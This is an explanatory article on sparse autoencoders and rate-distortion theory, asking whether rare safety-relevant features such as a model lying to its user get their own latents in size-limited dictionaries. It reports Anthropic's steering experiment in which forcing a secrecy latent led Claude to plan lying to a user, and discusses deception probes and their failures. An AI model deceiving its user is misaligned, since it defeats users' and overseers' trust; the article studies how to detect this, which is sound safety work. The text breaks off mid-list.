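# Which safety-relevant features survive when interpretability dictionaries are limited in size

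## What is an interpretability dictionary, and what limits its size?

A large language model is a neural network that reads text in small pieces, called tokens, and predicts which token comes next. The network has many layers, and each layer computes a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers for every token, called an activation. The activation holds the information about the text that the layer passes on, but people can't tell what that information is by looking at the numbers.

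Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. One of its main tools is a learned dictionary, a list of directions in the space of a network's activations. Ideally each direction stands for one thing that a person can name, such as French text, a bug in a computer program or the Golden Gate Bridge. A separate, small network approximates an activation as a weighted sum of a few dictionary entries. The approximation is almost never exact, because the dictionary has a fixed number of entries and the small network may use only a handful of them at a time. This loss of information is tolerable for many purposes, but some researchers hope to use dictionaries to detect when a model is deceiving people, and the entries they need concern things that may come up very rarely.

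### Activations as sums of features

The picture behind these dictionaries owes much to Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. A feature, in this picture, is a property of the input or of the model's state that the model represents. Each feature has a direction of its own, and an activation is a weighted sum of those directions:

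x ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here x is the activation, wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is the strength of feature i, which is zero when the feature is absent. Some of the best-known evidence that features correspond to directions comes from older work on word vectors, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". Researchers have not settled on a definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered several and leaned towards "a property for which a large enough network would reliably set aside a neuron", which they admitted is slightly circular.

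A space of d-number activations has at most d directions at right angles to each other. Models seem to represent far more than d features, and the proposed explanation is superposition, in which features share the space by using almost perpendicular directions. The number of such directions grows exponentially with d. Because the directions overlap slightly, features interfere with each other. When one feature is active, every feature with an overlapping direction appears slightly active too.

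Sharing dimensions causes little error when features are sparse, meaning that most are absent most of the time. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the smallest example. Two features, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. The positive part of h is read as the first feature and the negative part as the second. This is correct whenever at most one feature is present. When both are present, they cancel and are both read as absent, so the expected squared error is 2p². Storing only the first feature perfectly gives an expected error of p, so sharing is better whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.01, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it, a factor of fifty. The readout has to discard the wrong sign, because a purely linear readout recovers no more than half of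 each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

Elhage and colleagues observed the same tradeoff when they trained a small network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats the interference between features as distortion that comes with greater capacity. Rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, analyses this kind of tradeoff in general.

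These demonstrations use toy networks whose features the experimenters chose. In a real language model, nobody knows the features or their directions in advance, so researchers have to estimate both from activations.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual method of estimation is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that takes an activation apart and rebuilds it. Suppose the activation x has d numbers and the dictionary has n entries, with n much larger than d. The first step, the encoder, compares the activation with n learned patterns and sets negative results to zero:

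z = ReLU(Ex + a)

E is a matrix with n rows, one pattern per entry, and a is a vector of n learned offsets. ReLU is the function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The result z has n numbers, and most of them should be zero. The second step, the decoder, adds up the directions of the entries that remain:

x̂ = Dz + b

D is a matrix with n columns, each of which is the direction of one entry; b is a learned offset of d numbers, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts E, a, D and b over billions of activations so as to make the following loss small:

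loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, adds to the loss in proportion to the size of each nonzero zᵢ, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Without the penalty, nothing in training would keep the description short. Training uses no human labels, so the dictionary may contain features that its makers did not think to look for.

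Early papers called the dictionary's entries "features". *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a large public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind, called them "latents" instead, because researchers are trying to find out whether an entry matches a feature of the model.

The L1 penalty has a side effect. It charges for the size of zᵢ as well as for its presence, so training shrinks every active latent below its proper value. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, working at OpenAI, removed the penalty and fixed the number of active latents directly:

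z = TopK(E(x − b))

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the loss is only the reconstruction error. A third design, JumpReLU, gives each latent its own learned threshold and penalizes the number of active latents, regardless of how large their values are. The number of active latents can therefore vary from token to token, unlike in basic TopK. Lieberum and colleagues used JumpReLU throughout.

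The latents an SAE learns can be quite specific. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active latent in their largest dictionary represented that specific bridge. The next four most active latents responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of specific bridges, and famous landmarks such as Machu Picchu. These five latents all cover one word, and they overlap considerably.

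### Width, active latents and training data

Three things limit such a dictionary: its width (n, the number of latents), its L0 (the average number of latents active on a token), and the text the SAE learns from. Discussions of "size" often conflate them.

The computation needed to train an SAE grows with the product of its width and the number of training steps, according to Templeton and colleagues, whose three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Most public dictionaries are far narrower. For example, in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs of 16,000 and 65,000 latents on the smallest of the three Qwen3 models they studied. Covering a whole model multiplies the computation because every layer needs its own dictionary. Training the more than 400 SAEs in the main Gemma Scope release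 took over 20 percent of the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Google has since built a second collection for the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, 2026).

A higher L0 makes a description harder to understand, because each active latent is one more thing for a person to read and explain. A description with 1,000 active latents is too long to be much use. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, gives 20 to 200 as the usual range. An L0 at either extreme is useless. As L0 approaches d, the number of dimensions, good reconstruction becomes trivial. With an L0 of 1, an infinitely wide dictionary could hold a separate entry for every possible activation and reconstruct everything perfectly without explaining anything.

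Within the usual range, width and L0 can partly substitute for each other. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives figures for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. A Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 42 leaves 24.5 percent of the variance in the activations unexplained. Raising L0 to 82 reduces this to 20.6 percent. Quadrupling the width instead, with L0 at 38, reduces it to 21.3 percent, and doing both reduces it to 17.7 percent. Reconstruction error does not capture all of the benefit of a higher L0. When He and colleagues doubled L0 from 80 to 160, the share of variance explained hardly changed, but replacing the original activation with its reconstruction generally harmed Qwen3's predictions less.

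Training data also limits dictionary size. Lieberum and colleagues trained their narrowest SAEs on 4 billion tokens and those with a million latents on 16 billion. Storing the activations for 8 billion tokens, at one site in one layer of their 9-billion-parameter model, took about 100 tebibytes of disk, and the whole project used about 20 pebibytes. Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens for a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4. They also found that on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the number of tokens an SAE needs before it stops improving grows roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.6. A dictionary ten times as wide therefore needs about four times as much text, which leaves each latent with only about 40 percent as much to learn from. They point out that the amount of text per latent cannot keep falling indefinitely.

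Rare features give a dictionary few examples to learn from. A feature present on one token in ten million appears about 400 times in 4 billion tokens, and only if the text is of the right kind. Templeton et al. trained on text that contained no conversations in the format Claude uses to talk to users, and He et al. trained on educational web pages. Neither choice is unusual, but both datasets probably contain few examples of a model's own misconduct towards a user.

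A dictionary's nominal width also overstates how many latents it uses. Some latents stop firing during training, and because they no longer contribute to the reconstruction, ordinary training gives them little chance to recover. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it didn't fire over a sample of 10 million tokens. By that measure, about 2 percent of latents were dead in the 1-million dictionary, 35 percent in the 4-million one and 65 percent in the 34-million one, which left the largest with about 12 million alive. That is only about 11 times as many live latents as in the smallest dictionary, although the nominal width is 32 times as large.

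Better training greatly reduces the number of dead latents. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of latents died when they took no precautions. They then initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. With both changes, only 7 percent of their 16 million latents were dead. That left roughly 15 million alive, more than in Anthropic's nominally larger dictionary.

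Counts of dead latents can include working latents for rare features. A latent that correctly fires on one token in a hundred million would usually stay silent over a 10-million-token sample and be counted as dead. The number of live latents isn't a reliable count of features either, as Lieberum and colleagues warn that many of their latents probably overlap. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. They estimated that finding all of them, in every layer, would take much more computation than training the model had.

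### What makes a feature safety-relevant

Templeton and colleagues call a feature safety-relevant if it is plausibly connected to the ways AI systems may cause harm. Their examples include latents for security flaws in code, flattery, power-seeking, biological weapons and deception. The qualifier "plausibly" is warranted, since they state that they had not shown any of these latents to be useful for safety.

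The word "deception" is used for three different things. A model can represent the idea of lying, as it must to follow a novel about a swindler. It can recognise a lie in a text, for instance when a witness contradicts facts given two pages earlier. Or it can itself lie to the person using it. A monitor needs to detect this third kind, but a latent that tracks the idea of lying may not fire when the model lies.

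One of Anthropic's latents fired on passages about secrecy, such as those describing covert operations, secret court orders or anonymous donations. When the researchers forced it to five times its highest observed value, Claude planned, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user and keep a secret. The latent can evidently push the model towards lying, but the experiment did not test whether it is active when the model lies without such interference.

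Even the model's own lying is hard to identify. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve some outcome. That excludes honest mistakes and falsehoods with no intent to mislead. They compare a poker player, who bluffs because of what the opponent will think, with an opossum that plays dead by instinct. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably closer to the opossum. To label an example as strategic deception, researchers must make claims about the model's beliefs and goals, and often they cannot tell lying from role-play.

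The confusion affects probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on labeled activations to detect one property. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight earlier probes and found that some "deception" probes had in effect learned from examples of lying. Other probes learn to separate instructions to deceive from instructions to be honest. In the game used in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes of this kind did not rank the model's actual lies consistently, but they could still tell the two instructions apart when the response made no true or false claim. A probe can therefore score high on detecting "deception" by detecting an instruction.

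A dictionary might well have good latents for the idea of deception and none for the act, because stories about liars are common in ordinary text and cases of a model deceiving its user are rare. Templeton and colleagues found that their latents often responded both to abstract discussion of a thing and to instances of it. For example, their latent for security flaws fired on essays about vulnerabilities and on vulnerable code. If the same is true of deception, training a dictionary on text about lying might be enough to produce latents that also respond to actual lies. Templeton and colleagues describe their evidence as very preliminary.

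### Four fates of a feature

Suppose a model has a feature for "I am misleading this user", and someone trains an SAE on its activations. Ideally, the feature gets its own latent, which fires whenever the feature is present and only then. A monitor could then detect the feature by tracking that one latent's activation.

The dictionary may also merge the feature with others into one latent, because it has too few latents to separate them. A monitor that relied on a latent mixing deception with fiction and role-play would also flag requests for short stories.

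Narrower latents may also partly hide the feature. For example, a general latent for deception may fail to fire on some cases of financial fraud because a more specific latent fires instead. Karvonen and colleagues illustrate this with spelling, where a latent for words that begin with S may fire on 95 percent of them and miss an arbitrary 5 percent. Someone who inspected only the examples on which the latent fires would not notice the missing ones.

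Finally, the feature may have no latent and stay in the reconstruction error, x − x̂. The dictionary then doesn't describe the feature, but the model's activation still contains it, and a probe might still detect it there. The reconstruction error includes information the model uses. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent dictionary, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

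## What should a code with a limited budget throw away?

Training makes an SAE's reconstruction error as small as its budget allows. A feature should therefore get a latent if the latent removes enough error for the share of the budget it uses. Rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory behind audio and image compression, can be used to decide which parts of a signal to keep under a limited budget. The choice depends on what the budget counts, and an SAE's two main budgets, width and L0, can favor opposite kinds of feature.

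### The rate-distortion function

Suppose a sender describes a random quantity X to a receiver, who produces an approximation X̂. The rate is the number of bits the sender uses per sample, and the distortion is the average error of the approximation. In a 1959 paper Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out how low the rate can go if the distortion may not exceed a limit D:

R(D) = min I(X; X̂), over all p(x̂ | x) with E[d(X, X̂)] ≤ D

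The function d measures the error in reproducing x as x̂, such as the squared difference between them, and E is the average. The conditional distribution p(x̂ | x) is a rule, possibly random, for choosing the approximation x̂ given the true value x. The mutual information I(X; X̂) is the number of bits the approximation carries about the original. R(D) is the least information an approximation can carry while its average error stays at or below D.

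Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Rate Distortion Theory*, a textbook chapter, prove that this function falls or stays level as D grows and that its curve is convex. The first bits therefore remove the most error and later bits remove less. For a Gaussian (bell-curve) quantity with variance σ² and squared error, the function is

R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D) if D is below σ², and 0 otherwise

Each extra bit cuts the error to a quarter. If the permitted error is at least as large as the variance, the sender can transmit nothing and the receiver can guess the mean every time.

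Codes can approach the limit R(D) only by describing long runs of samples together. A sender with one bit for one Gaussian sample can do no better than report whether the value is above or below the mean. That leaves a mean squared error of 0.36σ², compared with 0.25σ² for the ideal code. An SAE encodes each activation separately, so the theory bounds its performance but does not predict it.

### Reverse water-filling

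A signal with several independent Gaussian components has to divide one budget of bits among them. If component i has variance σᵢ² and ends up with error Dᵢ, the total rate is the sum of the terms ½ log(σᵢ²/Dᵢ). To minimize this sum for a given total error, add the total error multiplied by a constant λ and set the derivative for each Dᵢ to zero. In natural logarithms this gives

−1/(2Dᵢ) + λ = 0, so Dᵢ = 1/(2λ)

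The right-hand side is the same for every component. Call it θ. No component needs an error larger than its variance, because guessing the mean already achieves that much. The full solution is therefore

Dᵢ = min(θ, σᵢ²)

and component i receives ½ log₂(σᵢ²/θ) bits if its variance exceeds θ, and none if it does not. The sender chooses θ so that the errors add up to the permitted total. Information theorists call the procedure reverse water-filling, after a picture in which each component is a column as tall as its variance and water stands at height θ. The code describes only the columns that rise above the water.

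If four components have variances of 16, 4, 1 and 0.25, and θ is 1, the largest gets two bits, the next gets one, and the other two get nothing. The total error is 3.25. A little extra rate removes error in proportion to the error that remains, so the sender should always give it to the component with the most error left. The component with variance 0.25 starts with less error than the others have after their bits are assigned, so the ideal code leaves it out entirely.

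A feature that appears on a fraction p of tokens with strength a has a variance of about p·a². If features were Gaussian, almost every rare one would have a variance below the water level, the threshold under which an optimal code spends no bits on a feature.

### Rare features are not Gaussian

A Gaussian component is nonzero on every sample and usually of a similar size, while an on-off feature is nearly always zero and occasionally large. The two can still have the same variance. A feature of strength 1 that is present on one token in 10,000 has a variance of about 0.0001, and so does a Gaussian component whose typical value is 0.01. Reverse water-filling depends only on variance, so it allocates the same number of bits to both.

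*Rate Distortion Behavior of Sparse Sources* (Weidmann and Vetterli, 2012) studied codes for on-off signals. A code for Gaussian components chooses in advance which components to keep for every sample. A sparse code picks the large components of each sample, so it must also use bits to record which ones it picked. An SAE does the same when it activates different latents on different tokens.

For a source that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, with distortion measured as the share of wrong symbols, the rate-distortion function is

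R(D) = H(p) − H(D), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is the entropy, the average number of bits needed to report whether the event happened. Weidmann and Vetterli proved that this function approaches a straight line as p goes to zero. A nearly ideal code can list the positions of the ones until the bits run out. Because the function is nearly linear for rare features, a bit used on a feature's last occurrence removes about as much error as a bit used on its first.

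Those returns are also much better than the variance suggests. In the pair above, the first fraction of a bit reduces error in the Gaussian component at a rate of 0.00014 per bit and in the on-off feature at about 0.07 per bit, roughly 500 times as fast. This agrees with an older theorem of Shannon's that no source is harder to compress under squared error than a Gaussian source with the same variance.

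Features also vary in strength when they are present. Weidmann and Vetterli modeled this by multiplying an on-off source by a Gaussian value. Once the code has recorded where the source is on, all further bits describe the values there. At a prevalence of 1 percent, one more bit per sample amounts to 100 more bits per occurrence, so the error falls very steeply. The model explained image compression at low rates but failed at higher ones, because the numbers that describe an image shrink gradually towards zero instead of dropping to exactly zero. Features in language models may well do the same, in which case the on-off model is only a first approximation.

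### The frontier for sparse autoencoders

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, carry the theory over to dictionaries by changing the unit of rate. Sender and receiver both hold the trained SAE, and the sender transmits only the active latents. The rate is L0 and the distortion is the mean squared error. The best possible tradeoff is then

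R*(D₀) = the smallest E‖z‖₀ of any SAE with E‖x − x̂‖² ≤ D₀

where ‖z‖₀ is the number of latents that are not zero. The dictionary itself costs nothing in this accounting. Width matters only because it restricts which SAEs are available.

For dictionaries in which every latent stands for exactly one feature, they prove an identity:

D + R = the expected number of active features

Suppose a token has five active features, each with a direction of length one at right angles to the others, and the dictionary reconstructs three of them. It uses three latents, and each of the two missing features adds one to the squared error. The number of active latents plus the squared error therefore equals the number of active features. This holds for every token because each active latent removes exactly one unit of error, so it also holds on average. A feature with no latent adds its prevalence to the distortion,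 so the best dictionary of width m holds the m most common features. Such a dictionary can gain or lose only whole features, so the frontier is shaped like a staircase.

The identity requires strong assumptions. The directions must be orthogonal and of length one, every feature must be either on or off, the SAE must have no learned offsets, and each of its patterns must be a sum of whole features. Orthogonality is the most restrictive assumption because it rules out superposition. Mencattini and colleagues present their theorems as principles and don't claim that they hold exactly for real SAEs. But when they trained small TopK SAEs on 20 synthetic features in six dimensions, where the directions can't all be orthogonal, the frontier for one-feature latents still looked like a staircase. Latents that mix several features can do better than this frontier when the features often occur together.

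The unit-length assumption matters most for rare features because it makes all features equally strong. Without it, an active latent removes a² units of error instead of one, where a is the feature's strength, and it matters whether the budget limits latents or activations.

### Four features and two budgets

Consider a model with four features that occur independently and have orthogonal directions. The numbers are invented.

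| Feature | Prevalence p | Squared strength a² | Error if omitted, p·a² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| French | 0.05 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Medicine | 0.01 | 4 | 0.04 |
| Lying to the user | 0.00001 | 25 | 0.00025 |

Suppose first that the dictionary has a width of three and there is no penalty on activations. Omitting a feature adds a² to the squared error on every token where the feature is present, or p·a² on average. The best dictionary therefore keeps the three features with the largest p·a² and drops the lying feature. It is nearly perfect by the usual measures, with an L0 of 0.26 and an error of 0.00025, less than a thousandth of the 0.34 that an empty dictionary would leave.

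Now suppose that width is unlimited and each active latent adds a penalty of 1.5 to the loss, as it could under JumpReLU. On a token where a feature is present, its latent removes a² of error. A latent for punctuation would remove only 1, so it would increase the loss. Latents for French, medicine and lying remove 2, 4 and 25, so all three stay. The L0 falls to 0.06 and the error rises to 0.2, all of it from punctuation. A feature's prevalence doesn't affect whether it is kept, because its latent incurs the penalty only on tokens where it also removes error.

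The width budget thus ranks the features as punctuation, French, medicine and lying, and the penalty on activity ranks them in the reverse order. TopK behaves much like the penalty because, on each token, it keeps the latents with the largest values, however rarely they fire on other tokens.

Real SAEs have both a limited width and a sparsity penalty. Each latent then lowers the loss by p(a² − 1.5). This value is 0.025 each for French and medicine, 0.000235 for lying, and negative for punctuation, so a dictionary with a width of three drops punctuation and keeps the other three. Adding a fifth feature for legal language, with a prevalence of 0.001 and a squared strength of 2, would displace lying because its value is 0.0005. Ordinary text has many features of that kind, so width is the limit that excludes lying, and relaxing the sparsity penalty would not bring it back.

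All of this assumes that the model represents lying strongly. With a squared strength of 1, lying would fail under either budget.

### Squared error has no term for danger

Mean squared error depends only on how often a feature occurs and how far it moves the activation, so the calculation ignores the consequences of a person failing to notice a lie. The mathematics does not require this measure, since the function d can penalize errors in any way. Cover and Thomas warn that squared error can be a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting a speech recording slightly in time, for example, produces a large squared error, although the two versions sound almost the same. Conversely, losing the lying feature adds very little squared error but could matter a great deal.

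A designer who knew the features could multiply the error of each by a weight, as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. In the four-feature example, lying would have to displace medicine to get one of the three latents. That would take a weight above 160 on the error from lying, because 0.04 divided by 0.00025 is 160. If lying were ten times rarer, the weight would have to exceed 1,600. Lying would also displace medicine, without any weight, if it were more than 160 times as common in the training text as it is in the example. In a real model no one knows the direction of the feature beforehand, so it isn't obvious which part of the error to multiply.

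One alternative is to measure distortion by how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activation. This would favor features that the model uses over features that only make up a large part of the activation. But the measure is still an average over tokens. If losing the lying feature increased the model's prediction loss by 5 bits on every token where the feature was present, the average loss would rise by only 0.00005 bits. The measure would also leave out harm to the user, since it only tracks the model's predictions.

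### Counting the cost in bits

L0 penalizes every active latent equally, whereas a code measured in bits penalizes rare ones more, because unexpected events take longer to describe. Reporting an on-off feature with prevalence p takes H(p) bits per token, or H(p)/p bits per occurrence. That is about 8 bits per occurrence at a prevalence of one in a hundred and about 21 at one in a million, so a feature 10,000 times rarer needs less than three times as many bits. If both features have strength 1, these are also the bits needed per unit of error removed.

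A feature's strength can easily make up for such a difference. In the four-feature example, removing a unit of error takes 3.6 bits for the punctuation feature, 2.9 for French, 2.0 for medicine and 0.7 for lying. A code with a limited number of bits but no limit on width would therefore keep the lying feature first.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose judging SAEs by such a count. They draw on the principle of minimum description length, a formal version of Occam's razor that prefers the explanation with the shortest complete description. The description of a set of activations has two parts, the active latents for each token and the decoder that turns them back into activations. For a token with L0 active latents, in a dictionary of n latents, the first part takes at most about

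L0 × (B + log₂ n) bits

where B is the number of bits for the strength of each active latent and log₂ n bits identify which latent it is. Doubling the width adds one bit per active latent.

The paper's example is a public SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. At 7 bits per value, it needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 numbers of the activation at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary with an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens would have an L0 of 1, but identifying the entry would take about 2,000 bits. (The paper gives 13,993, apparently because it multiplied the two terms in the formula instead of adding them.) The SAE's description is the shortest of the three, but the comparison favors the SAE because it leaves 7 percent of the variance unexplained, while the other two methods lose nothing.

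The decoder adds few bits per token if there is enough text. One more latent adds 768 numbers to it, or 5,376 bits at the same precision, and the sender transmits them only once. Over a billion tokens, that is about 0.000005 bits per token, compared with 0.00018 for reporting the occurrences of lying. Over ten million tokens, sending those 768 numbers would take three times as many bits as reporting the occurrences.

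Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of different widths and L0s to the same reconstruction error and compared their description lengths in bits. The widest and sparsest dictionaries had latents that resembled whole digits from the training set, while the narrow, dense ones had latents for small fragments. The dictionary with the shortest description was between these extremes and had latents for pen strokes that many digits share. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) applied the same criterion to DINOv3, a vision model, to compare ordinary latents with small groups of directions that become active together. At a fixed distortion, the groups needed fewer bits at every width and sparsity tested.

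Description length and L0 can also rank dictionaries differently when features occur together. Suppose "talking to a user" and "stating a falsehood" are each present on a tenth of tokens, independently. One latent for each gives an L0 of 0.2 and a description length of 0.938 bits per token. Three latents, one for both together and one for each alone, lower the L0 to 0.19 but raise the description length to 0.954 bits. If the two features coincided on 8 percent of tokens, the three latents would take only 0.685 bits and improve both measures. A separate latent for the combination always lowers L0, but it shortens the description only when the features coincide often enough. Ayonrinde and colleagues see this as a strength of description length, because it discourages dictionaries with dozens of latents for the letter P in different contexts. A monitor for lies may need to detect a rare combination,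 though it could check for the two latents together.

A hierarchical code needs fewer bits for rare features because it encodes a specific feature only when a broader one is already active. For example, it encodes "bird" only when "animal" is active. If lying to the user can happen only in conversations, and conversations make up a tenth of the text, encoding each lie takes a little under 15 bits instead of 18.

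However, minimizing description length does not by itself protect a rare feature. The procedure sets a maximum error and then finds the shortest description within it. If the tolerance in the four-feature example were 7 percent of the signal, as for the GPT-2 dictionary, the permitted error would be about 0.024. Omitting punctuation, French or medicine would exceed that. If the dictionary has to keep or drop features whole, the shortest description within the tolerance therefore omits only lying. Ayonrinde and colleagues also acknowledge that their criterion selects among finished SAEs, so using it requires training many SAEs first.

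### The model compresses first

In the four-feature example, the dictionary received features that were already separate. A real SAE receives activations into which the model has squeezed more features than there are dimensions. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* describes this as two nested rate-distortion problems. The model limits the information in its activations while still performing well enough on the task. The SAE then limits the activity of its latents while still reconstructing those activations with little error.

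The two stages measure distortion differently. The model's training favors features that help it predict text, while the SAE's training favors features that account for much of the activation. A feature for lying could be lost at either stage. If the model never represented it, no SAE could recover it, however wide, because the SAE's only input is the activation. If the model represented it weakly because it rarely helped with prediction, its squared strength would be small, and giving it a latent would do little to reduce the SAE's reconstruction error.

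Superposition also means that an SAE can reconstruct an activation perfectly and still miss features. Two features that share one number, h = f₁ − f₂, cancel when both are present. An SAE that reconstructs zero has no error on that token, even though its code shows both features as absent. The SAE's loss compares x̂ only with the activation, not with the underlying features.

Signal processing has an older version of this problem, in which a sensor takes a few noisy measurements of a sparse signal and must compress them. *Rate-distortion performance of lossy compressed sensing of sparse sources* measures the error against the hidden signal instead of the measurements. When the encoder and decoder both know which entries of the signal are nonzero, the best encoder first estimates the signal and then transmits its estimate. SAE researchers have a harder problem because they don't know which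 features are present and, outside toy models, have no record of the true features to measure error against.

Even an estimate of how many features a layer represents can nearly ignore the rare ones. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* computes the entropy of the latents' shares of total activation and converts it into a number of "effective" features. In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, 21,000 latents were active but the effective number was 5,600, because latents that fire rarely or weakly add little to the entropy. For the punctuation, French, medicine and lying features, the same formula gives about 2.2 effective features, and removing the lying feature would lower that number by about 0.003.

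## How rare can a concept be and still get its own latent?

If all features were equally strong, the best dictionary of a million latents would hold the million most common features, and rarer features would have no latent. Templeton and colleagues looked for such a cutoff in their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and found a gradual one, near a frequency of one divided by the number of alive latents.

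### Elements, cities, animals and foods

To test whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept, the researchers gave Claude a phrase naming it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and noted the five most active latents on the last token. Claude then described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept, or part of it, as the latent's main subject. A description of mid-century physicists "especially" Feynman would just pass, but "such as" Feynman would fail.

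Claude could list all the London boroughs when asked and could name dozens of streets in many of them. But the researchers found latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs, even in the dictionary with 34 million latents.

They then chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Each concept had a one-word name with few other common meanings, and the names ranged from frequent to very rare. To estimate a concept's frequency, the researchers searched text similar to the SAEs' training data for the name with a space on either side. Elements that appeared often in this text almost always had a latent, while those that appeared rarely or not at all did not have one.

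In each of the three dictionaries, the chance of finding a latent for a concept rose with the concept's frequency along an S-shaped curve. The chance passed 50 percent at a similar frequency in all four categories, and at a lower frequency in larger dictionaries. In each dictionary, this frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. When the researchers multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of alive latents, the three curves nearly coincided.

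Templeton and colleagues speculate that the pattern comes from Zipf's law, under which the nth most common thing is about 1/n as frequent as the most common one. If a dictionary holds the N most common features, the rarest of them would then be about 1/N as frequent as the most common.

The frequencies are rough. For example, a search for "lead" finds both the verb and the metal, and it misses the metal when a comma follows the word. The number of alive latents in the largest dictionary is also uncertain, because a working latent that fires on one token in 12 million would have a 43 percent chance of being counted as dead.

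A more serious problem is that the SAEs' training text closely resembled Claude's training text. A rare element may lack a latent because it seldom appeared in the SAE's training text or because Claude never represented it clearly, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

A dictionary can also represent a concept without giving it its own latent. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, but neither would pass the test.

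Rarity seems to have the same effect in images. An SAE trained on representations of bird photographs had no latent for purple underparts, which *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) attributes to the small number of birds that have them. The study also gives a reason for caution about larger dictionaries, since its scores for matching latents to labeled concepts rose with width even for untrained SAEs. More latents offer more chances of an accidental match. Anthropic's test is less prone to this problem because it considers five latents regardless of width.

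### From frequencies to dictionary sizes

The rule converts the number of alive latents into the frequency at which a concept has an even chance of getting its own latent. The table gives that frequency in terms of 100,000-token novels. Its first and last rows extrapolate the rule beyond the sizes Anthropic tested.

| Alive latents | Even chance at | Mentions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 (a common public size) | 1 token in 16,000 | 6 per novel |
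| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 novels |
| 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million | 1 in 27 novels |
| 12 million | 1 in 12 million | 1 in 120 novels |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 novels |

The lying feature in the earlier four-feature example was present on one token in 100,000, so it would need about 100,000 alive latents for a 50% chance of getting its own. The rule does not include a feature's strength. If a dictionary ranks features by p·a², where p is frequency and a is strength, a feature five times as strong as the typical city or vegetable feature could get a latent at 1/25 of the frequency.

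Chris Olah argues in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that Claude may well have a billion features, about 80 times the number of alive latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary. That dictionary had latents for some neighborhoods of San Francisco, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. If each neighborhood contains at least a hundred such places, Claude should have at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary. Olah compares these unseen features to dark matter and thinks it possible that researchers will never resolve features below some frequency, unless they find much more efficient methods. His estimate assumes that each coffee shop has its own feature. Claude might instead represent a shop by combining more common features, as in the New York example.

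The computation needed to train such a dictionary grows with its width times the amount of training text. Templeton and colleagues reason that if an SAE must train on some fixed number of examples of every feature, the text has to grow in proportion to the number of features. A dictionary 100 times as wide would then take 10,000 times the computation. Gao and colleagues measured slower growth on GPT-4, where the text needed rose as the number of latents to the power 0.65. At that rate, the computation would rise about 2,000-fold.

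### A guarantee for common features

The one-over-N rule is an observation about one model. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a theorem that relates a feature's prevalence to the dictionary size at which an SAE must recover it. They assume that an activation is exactly a sum of features,

x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_M w_M

where M is the total number of features, each direction wᵢ has length one, and exactly K of the strengths fᵢ are above zero on any input. They also need three conditions:

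- No combination of up to 2K directions comes close to cancelling out, so different sets of features cannot produce the same activation.
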